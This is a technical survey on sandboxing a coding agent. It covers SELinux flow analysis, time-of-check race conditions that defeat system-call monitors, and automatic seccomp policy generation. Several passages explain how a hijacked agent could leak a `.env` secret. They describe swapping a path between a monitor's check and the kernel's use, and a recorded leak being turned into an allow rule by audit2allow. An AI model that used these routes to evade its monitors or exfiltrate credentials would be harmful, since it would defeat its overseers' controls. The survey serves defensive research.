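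Guttman, Herzog and Ramsdell built SLAT at the research organisation MITRE to check goals of this form. The user describes the acceptable paths in a notation similar to regular expressions, and SLAT searches for a path that the policy allows but that doesn't fit the description. One example goal in its manual was that information from an ordinary user's processes could reach the raw disk only through the file-system administration programs. Raw disk access bypasses the permissions on individual files. SLAT found a counterexample in the policy distributed with SELinux, and Sarna-Starosta and Stoller's tool, PAL, later found the same one and a few others.

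Trusting a type moves the problem from the policy to the program. In the worked example, a small program could read the test output and give the agent only "passed" or "failed". The goal would then be that the secret reaches the agent only through this program. If someone later extended the program to also pass on error messages, the policy check would still succeed. Even a correct version leaks one bit per run, so the agent would need 240 runs to extract the access key.

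The exception for the developer's processes is much broader, because trusting `unconfined_t` means trusting the developer's browser, editor and backup job, and any of the agent's scripts that the developer runs.

Jaeger, Sailer and Zhang (2003), in *Analyzing Integrity Protection in the SELinux Example Policy*, asked whether the most trusted programs on a system could avoid depending on data that less trusted programs could change. The example policy, for Linux 2.4.19, had over 50,000 statements. Their tool, Gokyo, searched the policy for every type that a program outside the trusted group could write and a program inside it could read.

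The researchers found too many conflicts to consider together, so they went through them in small groups. For each conflict, they could trust the outside program too, remove it from the system, take away the permission, rewrite the rule, or require the trusted program to check the data before using it. For example, they trusted the program that sets the hardware clock because the start-up scripts used the same device. They removed a program that cleaned up temporary files because it could change the package manager's temporary files.

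The proposed trusted group had 30 types, about half of them for rarely used administration. In five places, a trusted program still had to check untrusted input. Gokyo could list these places but could not verify that the programs performed the checks. The kernel was one of the trusted types that had to check its input, because it reads data from network connections.

### Findings in other policies

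PAL translates an SELinux policy into a logic program, a set of facts and rules that software can query. Sarna-Starosta and Stoller applied it to version 1.1 of the example policy, which became about 23,000 lines with its abbreviations expanded and 8,400 with them kept. In about one second on a laptop of the time, PAL found 53 security contexts that could send information, directly or through others, into `shadow_t`, the type of sensitive password data. The query covers tampering with the password data, not reading it, and some of the 53 may have good reason to write there.

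PAL also searched for file types that certain background services could both modify and run, and found none. Such a type would let an attacker who took over a service plant a program and start it. The agent's policy would fail this test by design, because a coding agent has to write and run scripts.

SELinux's multi-level security gives processes and files ordered levels, such as secret and top secret, and already includes the goal that information may move up but not down. Hicks and colleagues (2010) expressed these rules as a logic program and confirmed that the reference policy's level rules met the goal, apart from its trusted exceptions. The random categories that separate containers use the same part of the security context, but they don't track where information goes.

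Much of the later work is on Android, which combines SELinux with ordinary file permissions and other controls. *BigMAC* (Hernandez, Tian et al., 2020) analysed the policies in phone firmware and found one case in which Android's central system process could load kernel modules. Code in a kernel module runs inside the kernel and can bypass SELinux, so an analysis of file permissions alone would miss the danger. *PolyScope* (Lee, Enck et al., 2021) analysed several of Android's access controls together and described two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

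A graph shows which accesses a policy permits, but not whether those accesses are needed. *Automatic Generation, Refinement and Analysis of Security Policies* (Wang, 2016) compared an Android policy with what the system did during a vendor's 665 functional tests. Wang's tool recorded 12,491 access patterns and found 320 rules that none of them justified, as well as 210 patterns that were too permissive. The vendor's policy engineers confirmed the findings. The comparison worked because the tests were a separate record of what the system was supposed to do, and an agent that gets a new task every hour has no such record.

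*Automated SELinux RBAC Policy Verification Using SMT* (2023) translates SELinux's role rules into formulas for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. It detects only role rules that are too permissive or too restrictive, and users must write any other requirements as formulas. *IFCIL* (2022) extends an SELinux policy language so that policy writers can state information-flow requirements next to the rules. This seems more practical for administrators, who would otherwise have to keep the requirements in a separate tool.

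*K-SELinux* (Kang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) formally defines the SELinux policy language in K, a framework for defining languages mathematically that includes a theorem prover. The resulting tool can check several kinds of requirement against one definition, whereas earlier tools each had their own model of what a rule meant. In real policies, it found contradictions caused by indirect information flow. The Android policies cited are from versions 8.0 and 9.0, released in 2017 and 2018, so the specific faults may no longer exist.

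*Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis* (2025) trains models to detect anomalies in SELinux policies. These models can help an analyst decide where to look, but only an exhaustive search can establish that no path exists.

### What it means to find no path

If a search of the full policy finds no path from `agent_secret_t` to the network except through trusted types, then no untrusted program can move the contents of `.env` to the network using the permissions that the analyst classed as carrying information. This result covers all sessions, including those in which an attacker controls the model, and doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do. It also rules out leaks through label changes, because reading a file doesn't change a process's label in SELinux.

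The results of an information-flow analysis depend on which permissions the analyst counts as flows. Sarna-Starosta and Stoller note that reading a file's attributes, such as the time of its last change, counts as a flow only if the analyst considers the attributes sensitive. They give file locking as an example of an operation that carries no information, but two cooperating programs could still communicate if one locks a file and the other tests whether it is locked.

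The graph describes types, not files. If an editor recreates `.env` and the new file takes the project's type, the search still correctly finds no path from `agent_secret_t`, but the password is now in a file labeled `agent_project_t`.

The result also assumes that the kernel enforces the policy without errors, which includes checking with SELinux before every flow. *Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module* (2020) describes earlier work that searched the kernel's code for paths from a system call to a flow that skip this check. The paper's own method assumes that most checks are in the right place and looks for misplaced ones. Neither method rules out a memory error that lets a program take over the kernel. Linux has no proof comparable to the one in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, which presents a computer-checked proof that seL4, a much smaller kernel, enforces limits on what each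 component can change.

A path in the graph doesn't mean information will ever travel along it. The search assumes that every domain passes on everything it reads to everything it can write. It also ignores the order of events, so it would report the path from `.env` to the network even if the agent always pushed before it ran the tests.

The graph doesn't record order, so it can't be used to check R3. It can't check R4 either, because all branches lie behind the same network node. That node also covers the hosting service, the model's vendor and an attacker's server, so the graph can't show what happens to data after it leaves the machine. For R1, the analyst only has to look at the types that the agent can write, directly or through other programs.

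### When the agent and its tools share a domain

The example policy had two domains, but agents often run everything in one, as in the earlier SELinux policy. If `test_t` becomes `agent_t` in the six rules, rules 2 and 4 become identical, and so do rules 3 and 5. The path from the secret to the network shrinks to two edges:

`agent_secret_t` → `agent_t` → network

Rule 3 no longer matters, and a separate type for test output would change nothing. The administrator has to remove the agent's access to either the secret or the network. In general, there is a two-edge path from every type the shared domain can read to every type it can write. The search would report the same path whether the agent keeps the password inside the test process or posts it on a website, because the kernel does not distinguish between programs in the same domain.

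In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that agents will eventually turn malicious, so they count a sensitive file as leaked if an agent may both read it and write to an outgoing connection. Their design lets the user write policies as logical formulas, uses Z3 to check that a configuration satisfies them, and enforces the result with eBPF and a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program. They report no experiments, so how well it works with real agents is unknown.

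To make the policy less restrictive, Lu and colleagues let it depend on time. The resulting two-state rule for R2 blocks the same push.

ClawLess also proposes a permission called Visible, which lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it. This removes the edge from the secret to the agent in the graph, and a trusted program has to use the credential on the agent's behalf. Visible works for a login to the hosting service, but not for the project's tests. ClawLess runs scripts in an inner sandbox that can never have more permissions than the agent, so the tests can't read `.env` if the agent can't.

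SELinux has no such hierarchy, so `test_t` can read a file that its parent process can't. Using this requires someone to assign programs to domains, and the agent can change the programs. In the repaired policy, the agent still writes the tests that run in `test_t`. It can't read the password or send it out, but it can write a test that uses the password to delete everything in the database. Throughout that session, the flow graph contains no path from the secret to the network, and R2 holds.

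## Race conditions between checking a system call and carrying it out

Searching an SELinux policy gives reliable results only if the kernel carries out the same access it checked. This is largely true of SELinux, because its checks run deep inside the kernel. But a monitor that inspects a system call on entry may approve one file while the kernel opens another, as researchers have demonstrated in attacks on real monitors.

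### How an argument changes after the check

A program can have several threads that run at the same time and share memory. When a thread calls openat, it passes the memory address of the path, and the kernel copies the path from that address a little later. If a monitor reads the path before the kernel copies it, another thread can change the path between the two reads.

Suppose a monitor lets the agent read any project file except `.env`, and the agent runs a script with two threads.

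| Step | What happens | Path in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread A calls openat with the address of a path | `src/login.py` |
| 2 | The monitor reads the path and approves the call | `src/login.py` |
| 3 | Thread B overwrites the path | `.env` |
| 4 | The kernel reads the path and opens that file | `.env` |
| 5 | Thread A reads the secret, while the monitor's log names the source file | `.env` |

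Thread B needs no special privilege, and the kernel works as designed. An agent is very unlikely to do this by accident, so the race matters mainly when someone has hijacked the agent or the agent runs hostile code, for instance from a downloaded package.

Numbers passed in registers aren't open to this race, because the kernel copies them once, when the call enters the kernel. A seccomp filter that followed a pointer would perform the read in step 2.

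### Mistakes in building Janus

Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, describes the faults he and his colleagues found while building Janus, a sandbox for Unix programs. Janus paused a program at each sensitive call, and a separate monitoring process decided whether to allow the call.

One fault in Janus came from keeping its own copy of information that the kernel already had. A policy allowed a program to use port 80 over TCP but not over UDP, so Janus recorded the protocol of each socket when the program created it. The programmers had forgotten dup2, a call that can make an existing file descriptor (the number a program uses to refer to a socket) refer to a different socket. A program could therefore put a UDP socket behind a descriptor that Janus had recorded as TCP. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and others had read it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a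 rewrite several years later. Janus also made mistakes when it worked out for itself which file a path referred to. For example, `/proc/self/cwd` refers to the current folder of whichever process looks it up, so it leads to different folders for the monitor and the monitored program.

Other faults were unrelated to timing. A program with access to a secret but not the network could pass an open file to a second program that had network access. It did this over a local socket, which Janus didn't check. R2 has to prevent the same kind of leak. Refusing a call could also make things worse. Programs that start as root often call setuid to give up that privilege, and Garfinkel found several common FreeBSD services that didn't check whether the call had worked. If a sandbox refused the setuid call, these services would keep running as root.

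In these races, another thread or process could change the text of an argument, a symbolic link in the path, the location of the program's current directory, which directory was current, or the socket a file descriptor referred to after the check but before the call was carried out. Janus dealt with changes to arguments by copying them into kernel memory, and the code for this took up about a quarter of its kernel module. It refused to run multi-threaded programs. That was tolerable in 2003, when few Linux programs used threads, but many of the tools a coding agent runs today depend on them.

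### Attacks on three wrapper systems

Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) tested whether these races could be exploited in practice. A system-call wrapper is code that runs in the kernel just before and just after a call, where it can check, change or log the arguments. Watson tried three wrapper systems for BSD-family operating systems, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK), Systrace and CerbNG, and bypassed all three.

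For GSWTK, he tried the attacks on some of the wrappers that came with the system and read the code of the rest. Of 23 wrappers, 16 had at least one vulnerability. Among the examples he lists, the wrappers without one relied on the system-call number or the kernel's own record of the process's privileges, neither of which the program can change after the check. Under Systrace, he made a program use a network address that its policy forbade. He also made an experimental version of sudo log the wrong command line. An administrator reading that log would have had no reason to suspect the error, which is a problem for anyone using call records to reconstruct what an agent did.

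Making the monitor faster doesn't seem to help. In GSWTK, the gap between checking a call and carrying it out often lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or roughly 2 to 5 microseconds on Watson's machine. In Systrace, where a separate process makes the decision, it lasted over 100,000 cycles. Watson's attacks succeeded every time against both.

Watson argues that wrappers only seem to meet Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor, because a wrapper and the kernel don't coordinate their access to the data they both read. Wrappers are small and run inside the kernel on every call, but the arguments a wrapper checks may not be the ones the kernel uses.

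### Why "continue" is unsafe in seccomp user notification

Seccomp user notification is a modern version of the same design, in which a filter passes a call to a supervising process. The kernel pauses the calling thread, and the supervisor can read the program's memory before it replies. The supervisor can return an error or a result of its own, or tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

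If the supervisor approves a path and replies "continue", the kernel reads the path from the program's memory again, and another thread may have changed it while the supervisor was deciding. Because of this race, the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns developers not to implement a security policy with user notification, and recommends it only where a more privileged process supervises a less privileged one.

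The danger described in the warning comes from continuing the original call after approving its arguments, so the warning, read literally, would also rule out sandboxes that use notification carefully. A supervisor that performs the operation itself, or always returns an error, doesn't depend on the program's memory staying the same. Continuing also does no harm if another kernel mechanism would refuse the changed call. For instance, if a Landlock rule confines writes to the project folder, a supervisor's mistaken approval can't let the agent write elsewhere.

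### When the name stays the same and the file changes

Copying an argument once, to a place the program can't reach, closes the race in the table, but the file system can still change. The kernel looks up a path one folder at a time and follows any symbolic links along the way. Suppose a monitor approves a write to `build/report.txt`, and another process then replaces the `build` folder with a symbolic link to a folder outside the project. The kernel receives the same path the monitor approved but writes outside the project, which breaks R1. Watson calls changes to the argument itself syntactic races and changes to what it refers to semantic races.

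Some sandboxes resolve every link in a path and check the result. Garfinkel points out that any folder on the resolved path may become a link a moment later. He also describes three attempts to prevent the race by forbidding certain operations, such as creating or renaming links. Each left a gap, because a program could still rename the folder containing a link.

Any privileged program that checks a name and then uses it again has this problem, even if it does not monitor other programs. The most detailed measurements come from container runtimes, the programs that prepare a container's file system. Naeem and Henry (2026), in *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, study a flaw in runc, the runtime that Docker uses. Before mounting a folder, runc checked that the destination was inside the container. It then passed the destination's name to the kernel, which looked it up again. An attacker who could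 replace the destination with a link between the check and the second lookup gained access to the host's files.

The gap had a median length of about 28 microseconds, which is an upper bound. The attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 ordinary attempts. In 685 others, runc refused the swapped folder, and in the remaining 712 the attack lost the race.

Naeem and Henry's tool, Chronos, controls the attack's timing instead of leaving it to chance. It uses seccomp user notification to pause runc at the mount call, makes the swap from a process that has only the attacker's permissions, and then tells the kernel to continue. This relies on the behaviour that the manual page warns about. The attack succeeded in all 100 runs, and in 50 runs of the repaired version, runc mounted onto the original folder every time. A real attacker can't pause runc, so the 100 successes show that the flaw is present but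 not that every attack would work. The ordinary success rate depends heavily on the set-up, and in other experiments on the same flaw it ranged from 8% to 94%.

### Repairs that looked complete

When a test loses the race, the attack fails just as it would against a repaired program. Two simpler checkers, which tested only whether the attack had taken effect, reported the vulnerable runc as repaired in 800 trials where the swap hadn't happened before the mount. Chronos avoided this error because it classifies a version as fixed only with positive evidence, for example that the paused call reached the original folder despite the swap.

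Naeem and Henry applied the method to repairs that developers had already released. All 22 repairs they tested against the original attack stopped it. Of the 14 they also tested against variants, 2 failed.

One race condition was in rpm, which installs software packages on many Linux systems. Version 4.18.0 mostly changed permissions through files it had already opened, but it still used the file's name when an upgrade left the contents unchanged. Debian 12's security tracker listed its rpm package as fixed although the package had the same gap. The other race condition was in chrony, which keeps a computer's clock accurate. To exploit it, an attacker must already control chrony's service account. An ordinary attack succeeded once in 1,200 attempts, so few testers would have found the flaw by repetition. Seccomp or SELinux confinement can block the attack.

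runc's fix for the mounting flaw reintroduced an older flaw. The list of affected versions didn't reflect this until 21 months later.

Most of these cases are flaws that someone had already reported, so the study can't show how common such races are. Chronos also excludes races in which another thread changes a call's arguments in memory, so its figures don't measure how often the attack in the table would succeed. Watson's experiments are better evidence on that.

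### Keeping the arguments still

A monitor could make the memory that holds the arguments read-only until the call finishes. Watson describes several systems that tried something like this. The kernel protects memory in whole pages, usually 4,096 bytes, so a legitimate thread that needs to write to other data on the same page would crash or behave oddly. The monitor must also protect every other route to the page, such as a file that the program has mapped into memory. Watson found mistakes of this kind in CerbNG.

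Copying the arguments avoids the problem with whole pages. The SLIC system kept copies in the kernel and had both the wrapper and the kernel read them. This required changes to the kernel's copying routines, and Watson considered the performance overhead significant. Linux's new io_uring filters get a similar benefit with less overhead by using a copy that the kernel makes anyway. None of these measures prevents file-name races, since they protect only the text of the path.

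### Checking the object the kernel has found

LSM hooks avoid both kinds of race for most operations on files and network connections. By the time the kernel calls the hook for opening a file, it has copied the path and found the file. SELinux, AppArmor, Landlock and eBPF programs at these hooks then decide whether to allow access to that file, and if they do, the kernel opens that same file. If someone swaps a folder for a link beforehand, the hook checks the file the link leads to.

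An eBPF program has this advantage only at a suitable hook. Naeem and Henry also tried a program that ran as the mount call entered the kernel and sent the process a stop signal. In all 200 trials with the vulnerable runc, the process stopped only after the mount had finished. A monitor that responds to a bad call with a signal may therefore act too late, whereas returning an error from an LSM hook prevents the operation.

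Watson recommended checks inside the kernel, but warned that they don't remove every race. A check is safest when the kernel holds a lock that prevents changes to the object being checked. Some frameworks let a check consult an outside process, and the kernel can't hold some locks while it waits for the answer.

### Opening first and using the open file

A program that must check and use files on someone else's behalf can open each file or folder by name once, then check and use it through its file descriptor, the number that stands for the open object. The descriptor keeps referring to the same object even if someone renames it or puts a link in its place.

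openat2 helps with the first step because it can refuse any path that leads out of a chosen folder, including through a link. The older mount call has no such option, but the newer open_tree and move_mount accept descriptors. Switching to descriptors is easy to do incompletely. When crun, another container runtime, began mounting through descriptors, it still opened the folder by name without checking what it had opened, and a later change fixed this.

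These calls suit trusted programs such as runtimes and sandbox supervisors. They don't restrict the agent's own scripts, which can use an older call instead, and a seccomp filter can't check which options a script passes to openat2.

### Letting a trusted helper make the call

Delegation removes the second read by having a trusted helper process make the call. In Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum's *Ostia*, the sandboxed program can't open files or create network connections itself. A small kernel module blocks those calls, and a library inside the program turns them into requests to the helper. The helper checks the request against the policy, opens the file and passes the descriptor back. The program then reads and writes through the descriptor without further checks.

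The helper holds its own copy of the path, so no thread in the sandboxed program can change it. Ostia can therefore run multi-threaded programs, unlike Janus. Its kernel module has about 200 lines, compared with 1,400 for the module in the second version of Janus. The helper still has to look up the path in a file system that other programs can alter, so it avoids file-name races by opening files in ways that don't follow unexpected links. A helper that checked a name and then opened it without this precaution would have the same flaw as runc.

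The extra steps increased the time to open a file from 4 microseconds to 31. Serving web pages, decompressing a file and encoding audio all slowed by less than 1%, but building a small program from source took 24.5% longer. Garfinkel and colleagues regarded the build as a worst case that sandbox users would rarely encounter. Coding agents build software routinely, so the build figure is more relevant to them, although times on modern hardware would differ.

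Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's agent sandbox, delegates less to its supervisor, since Landlock enforces its path rules and opening a file normally doesn't involve the supervisor. When the rules name particular hosts, the supervisor duplicates the program's socket, copies the destination address once, checks the copy, and connects to the copied address itself. It never has the kernel continue the original call, which the manual page warns about.

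This increased the time for a small exchange between two sandboxed programs from about 20 microseconds to about 55. A request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second, so an agent's user wouldn't notice the difference. However, when Sandlock captures file changes for later review, its supervisor by default also handles calls that open or change files, which brings back the overhead of delegation.

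Starting a program is harder to delegate because execve replaces the program in the process that calls it. Ostia added a call that starts a program from an already open file. Sandlock has to let the original execve continue. When it needs to inspect the arguments, it first freezes every thread and process that could change them, and it refuses the call if it can't freeze them all. Wang and Zheng still advise against treating the arguments as a security boundary, since a program can rename a forbidden tool or do the same work itself.

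Wang and Zheng ran ten tests of Sandlock's restrictions, and all gave the right result. None of the tests tried to change an argument while Sandlock was checking it, so the evidence that Sandlock prevents races comes from its design and not from a test like Watson's.

### What remains after the races are closed

R1 gains the most from a better hook, because whether a write stays inside the project depends on which file the kernel finds. Even with that hook, R3 can fail because of a race between calls. For example, a monitor might confirm that the tests have passed and allow Git to commit all changed files. Git reads those files one after another, and a background process that the agent started earlier could edit one before Git reads it. Each call would pass a correct check on the right file, but the commit would contain untested code. To prevent this, the monitor would have to block other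 edits until Git finishes.

The table shows what happens to each type of fault when a sandbox moves its checks to LSM hooks.

| Fault | With checks at LSM hooks |
|---|---|
| An argument changes after the check | gone for operations that the hooks cover |
| A name leads to a different file after the check | gone for operations that the hooks cover |
| The monitor's own records differ from the kernel's | less likely, but possible when an eBPF program keeps its own state |
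| Another program outside the policy does the forbidden work | remains |
| A program reacts badly to a refusal | remains |
| Something changes between two calls that belong to one action | remains unless the monitor treats them as a unit |
| The call doesn't reveal the branch or the user's request | remains |

No hook on the machine's system calls can change the last row, because the paired sessions for R4 and R5 look the same to the kernel even without a race.

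## Experiments in generating policies from program code and from recorded runs

Even a monitor with no race conditions enforces only the rules that someone has to write for it. Few developers could list the system calls their programs make, since most calls happen inside libraries. Researchers have therefore built tools that derive the rules by analysing a program's code, by recording its runs, or by compiling a more abstract policy.

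### Two methods and their opposite errors

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it and lists every system call it might make, while recording runs the program and lists the calls it made. The following C program shows how each method goes wrong (`read_file` and `file_size` stand for short helper functions).

```
 1  void save(char *text)   { /* opens cache.txt and adds the text */ }
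 2  void upload(char *text) { /* connects to a server and sends the text */ }
 3  void (*actions[])(char *) = { save, upload };
 4  int mode = 0;               /* nothing ever changes this */
 5
 6  int main(void) {
 7    char *text = read_file("notes.txt");
 8    if (file_size("cache.txt") > 1000000)
 9      unlink("cache.txt");
10    actions[mode](text);
11  }
```

The program copies some notes into a cache file, first deleting the file if it has grown too large. Line 10 calls a function through a table of pointers. Because `mode` is always 0, that function is always `save`.

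Suppose a developer records one run while the cache is small. The recording doesn't contain unlink, so the resulting filter blocks that call. The program works until the cache passes a million bytes, perhaps months later. When it then calls unlink, the kernel either kills the program or returns an error. This program ignores the error, so the cache keeps growing.

Static analysis includes unlink because it covers both outcomes of line 8. But an analysis that doesn't track the value of `mode` must treat every function in the table as a possible target of line 10, so the resulting policy also allows network connections. An attacker who takes over the program through a bug can then use the network.

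| System calls | Filter from one recorded run | What the program does | Filter from static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| openat, read, write | allows | makes these calls in every run | allows |
| unlink | refuses | makes this call when the cache is full | allows |
| socket, connect | refuses | never makes these calls | allows |

No tool can avoid both errors for every program, because deciding whether a program ever reaches a given line would solve the halting problem.

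The web server Nginx shows the same split. In *Confine*, Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues found by static analysis that it needs 160 calls, whereas an earlier group had recorded only 76. They then searched Nginx's code for calls that a recording would probably miss. Nginx deletes old cached files only when its cache is full, so a longer recording would not capture the deletion unless the test requests happened to fill the cache. It uses lstat only to display a folder's contents, which visitors rarely ask for, and getsockopt and getsockname only when an administrator upgrades the server without dropping connections.

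### How four static tools work

A static tool has to find each system call's number and work out which calls the program can reach. Finding the number is usually easy, since compiled code tends to load it as a constant into a register just before the instruction that makes the call. Working out which calls are reachable is hard because of function pointers like those in line 3.

*sysfilter*, by DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues, generates a policy from the compiled program and its libraries. The tool follows direct function calls from the program's entry points. It then adds every function whose address the program stores, since the program might call it through a pointer, and removes those whose addresses appear only in unreachable code. At each remaining system-call instruction, it traces back to the constant that sets the system-call number in the register. If the number comes from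 memory, the tool stops, because its list of system calls might be incomplete.

The tool analysed 30,398 C and C++ programs from Debian. The median program could make 90 of the kernel's 347 calls, and no program could make more than 215. Even `/bin/false`, which does nothing except report failure, needs 40, mostly to load its libraries. DeMarinis and colleagues found that, across 23 known kernel vulnerabilities, the share of programs that could still make the calls involved ranged from 0.09% to 64%.

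They also ran 411 programs under their filters through about 38,500 of the programs' own tests, and all the tests passed. They left out tests that started arbitrary external programs, such as shell scripts. That exclusion is reasonable for a database, but a coding agent mainly runs external programs.

Confine, a tool by Ghavamnia and colleagues, derives one filter for a whole Docker container. It runs the container and records which programs start in the first 30 seconds. It then lists the C library functions that each program and its libraries import, and looks up the system calls behind each function in a map built from the library's source code. This is cruder than sysfilter's method, since a program may import a function and never use it. For programs in Python or Perl, Confine analyses the interpreter, so it allows every Python script the same system calls.

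Confine blocked at least 145 of 326 system calls for about half of 150 container images. Four images failed. Three ran Go programs that Confine couldn't analyse, and the fourth, Elasticsearch, can make system calls from Java by a route that Confine doesn't cover. The researchers counted an image as working if it started, kept running and produced the same log messages as without the filter. They also benchmarked ten popular images.

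Ghavamnia and colleagues report that, across all the images combined, the filters neutralised 51 known kernel vulnerabilities in addition to the 25 that Docker's default filter blocks. According to their breakdown, 26 of the 51 depend on ioctl, a call for controlling devices, and only one image could do without it. Only seven vulnerabilities were neutralised in more than 130 images, so a typical container is protected against far fewer than 51 additional vulnerabilities.

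*Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2021) presents Chestnut, which generates filters from either source code or a compiled program. From source, it collects the system calls during compilation. In a compiled program, it works backwards from each system-call instruction to find the call number. Across 18 applications, the source version allowed an average of 47 calls and the binary version 61. The filters blocked more than 61% of 175 kernel vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit through system calls. A production Nginx server ran under a Chestnut filter for six months without a crash, which is better evidence of compatibility than a test suite, although it covers only one program and one configuration.

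In *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction*, Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues distinguish a server's start-up from the period when it answers requests, as Jia and colleagues did for their stateful filters. An expert marks the function where the server begins serving, and the tool works out which system calls are still reachable from there. The filter takes effect at that point and blocks all other calls.

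Blocking a server's start-up system calls once it begins serving requests depends on resolving function pointers precisely, because a single false link from the serving code to a start-up function would keep that function's calls allowed while the server runs. For one pointer in the Apache web server, a standard analysis produced 136 possible targets, only seven of them real. The researchers removed many false targets by checking whether a function's argument types match the call. Across six servers, the method disabled 51% more security-critical calls than tools that only remove unused library code. It neutralised 53 kernel vulnerabilities, 13 of which those tools couldn't prevent.

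| Tool | Starts from | Calls still allowed | Known kernel vulnerabilities blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| sysfilter | compiled program | median 90 of 347 | depends on the program; 23 tested |
| Confine | container image and C library source | 181 or fewer of 326, for half the images | 51 beyond Docker's default, over all images |
| Chestnut | source code or compiled program | average 47 or 61 of 349 | over 61% of 175 |
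| Temporal specialization | source code and a hand-marked transition | fewer once the server is serving | 53 |

The rows aren't directly comparable. For Nginx, sysfilter allows 128 calls and Confine allows 160, but Confine's policy must also cover the other programs in the container and the calls Docker itself requires.

### More precise filters

Later tools mostly try to shrink the list of allowed calls further. *C2C* (Ghavamnia, Palit and Polychronakis, 2022) also blocks calls that only disabled features need, and neutralises 88 vulnerabilities, which is 32 more than earlier tools. *SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) derives separate filters for a server's phases from the compiled program, so it doesn't need the source code.

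*B-Side* (2024) reports an average of 43 system calls per program across 557 Debian programs, against 271 and 95 for two earlier tools. Its F1 score, which combines missed and unnecessary calls on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.81 on popular applications, against 0.31 and 0.53. In a filter, though, a missed call can crash the program, while an unnecessary one only leaves a little more of the kernel exposed.

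None of the four main tools restricts a call's arguments. sysfilter traces some arguments during its analysis, but only to find which libraries and programs a program will load. A later paper, also titled *Confine*, filters on argument values in experiments with 27 Docker images. Seccomp can't follow pointers, so such a filter still can't check a path.

### What the counts measure

These experiments measure attack surface (how much of the kernel an attacker can reach from inside the program) and compatibility (whether the program still works). Both matter for seccomp's purpose as stated in the kernel documentation. The vulnerability counts are based on known flaws, so they are only a rough guide to undiscovered ones.

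None of the experiments shows that a generated rule matches what the program's owner wants. Suppose a tool produced the exact list of calls needed for the session in the worked example. The list would include execve to run the tests, openat and write to edit the code, connect to push, and unlinkat to delete the obsolete file. A filter that allowed only those calls would still let the agent violate all five requirements by writing outside the project, uploading `.env`, committing untested code, changing the main branch and deleting the wrong file.

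### Recording runs

Systrace, one of the monitors that Watson bypassed, can also generate policies by tracing a program. SELinux's audit2allow reads the log of refused accesses and prints the allow rules that would have permitted them. AppArmor's aa-genprof and aa-logprof similarly propose rules from logged accesses, using file paths, and ask the user to accept, broaden or reject each one. Podman can build a seccomp profile by tracing a container's system calls.

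The quality of a recording depends on what the container does while it is being recorded. *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (Wan, 2017) uses automatic testing instead of relying on the developer to exercise the container, and the testing took under eleven minutes per sandbox. *RSDS* (2020) combines recording with static analysis and reports policies that allow 69% to 86% fewer system calls than Docker's default without affecting the containers it tested. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) uses recording but also takes account of the environment in which the container runs.

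Missing a rare path is the well-known weakness. For an agent, recording something it should not have done may be worse. Take the ping attack from the worked example, in which the agent reads `.env` and leaks the secrets. Suppose the developer runs this session under the SELinux policy in permissive mode, where the kernel logs forbidden accesses but lets them happen. The log then contains a refusal to let `agent_t` read `agent_secret_t`. From that entry, audit2allow prints a rule like this:

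```
allow agent_t agent_secret_t:file { open read };
```

If the developer installs the new rule, the policy no longer protects the secret. In the flow-analysis graph, the rule adds an edge from the secret to the agent, which already has an edge to the network. The next leak will produce no refusal and no log entry.

Someone could reject the rule, but Schreuders and colleagues found that most participants failed to reject such rules when a recording included a Trojan horse. The rule above is easy to catch because the type has a revealing name. In a seccomp recording of the same session, the leak would mostly add calls that Git needs anyway, so a reviewer would see almost no sign of it.

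Canella and colleagues offer recording only as an optional refinement of their static filters, for use in a "controlled, benign environment", which excludes an agent that reads web pages and installs packages. DeMarinis and colleagues also require the program they statically analyse to consist of benign code. If a hijacked agent writes a script that uploads `.env`, a static tool will correctly find that the script needs the network and will allow network access.

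### Compiling rules from an abstract policy

System-call rules can also be derived from a statement of what should be allowed. In ClawLess, Lu and colleagues write policies about permissions such as Read and Write, and a compiler uses a fixed table to translate these into system-call rules.

| Object | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|
| File | read, mmap, sendfile | write, mmap, sendfile |
| Folder | getdents | mkdir, rmdir, creat |
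| Socket | recvfrom, recvmsg | sendto, sendmsg |

Another permission, NoExecute, covers execve for files, and clone and fork for processes. One call can require several permissions. For example, sendfile copies data directly from a file to another file or a connection, so the agent needs Read on the source and Write on the destination.

The table shows why the translation is hard. A program can also send data over a connection with the ordinary write call, so a handler for write has to know whether the file descriptor refers to a file or a socket. In Lu and colleagues' example handler for read, an eBPF program looks up the descriptor in a table of paths. The table of paths has to stay correct whenever the agent opens, closes or duplicates a descriptor. Janus's programmers overlooked dup2 in the same kind of bookkeeping. The checks also run as the call enters the kernel, where argument races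 are possible unless the user-space kernel copies the arguments first.

The solver Z3 can confirm that a configuration satisfies the formulas, but it does not check the table or the handlers. If the table omitted a call that can write files, the formal check would pass and the agent could still write files.

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, avoid part of this problem by analysing tool code at a higher level. A tool here is a program, often written by a third party, that the agent's harness calls. Adam and colleagues argue that the write call is too general for a policy because it might change a file, send data to a server or pass a message to another process. Their analysis therefore looks for library functions with a clearer meaning, such as the standard function for writing a file.

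Their example is a tool whose description promises to write some text to a file. The code also sends usage statistics, including the length of the text, to an outside server. The analysis produces a short summary, which they call a synopsis:

- the path affects a file write;
- the text affects a file write;
- the text affects a network write.

The third line contains information missing from the description. The harness compares the synopsis with the policy for the current task and refuses the call if the policy forbids network writes. The analysis reports what the tool could do, and permission comes from a separate policy, whereas sysfilter and Confine derive permissions from the analysis itself.

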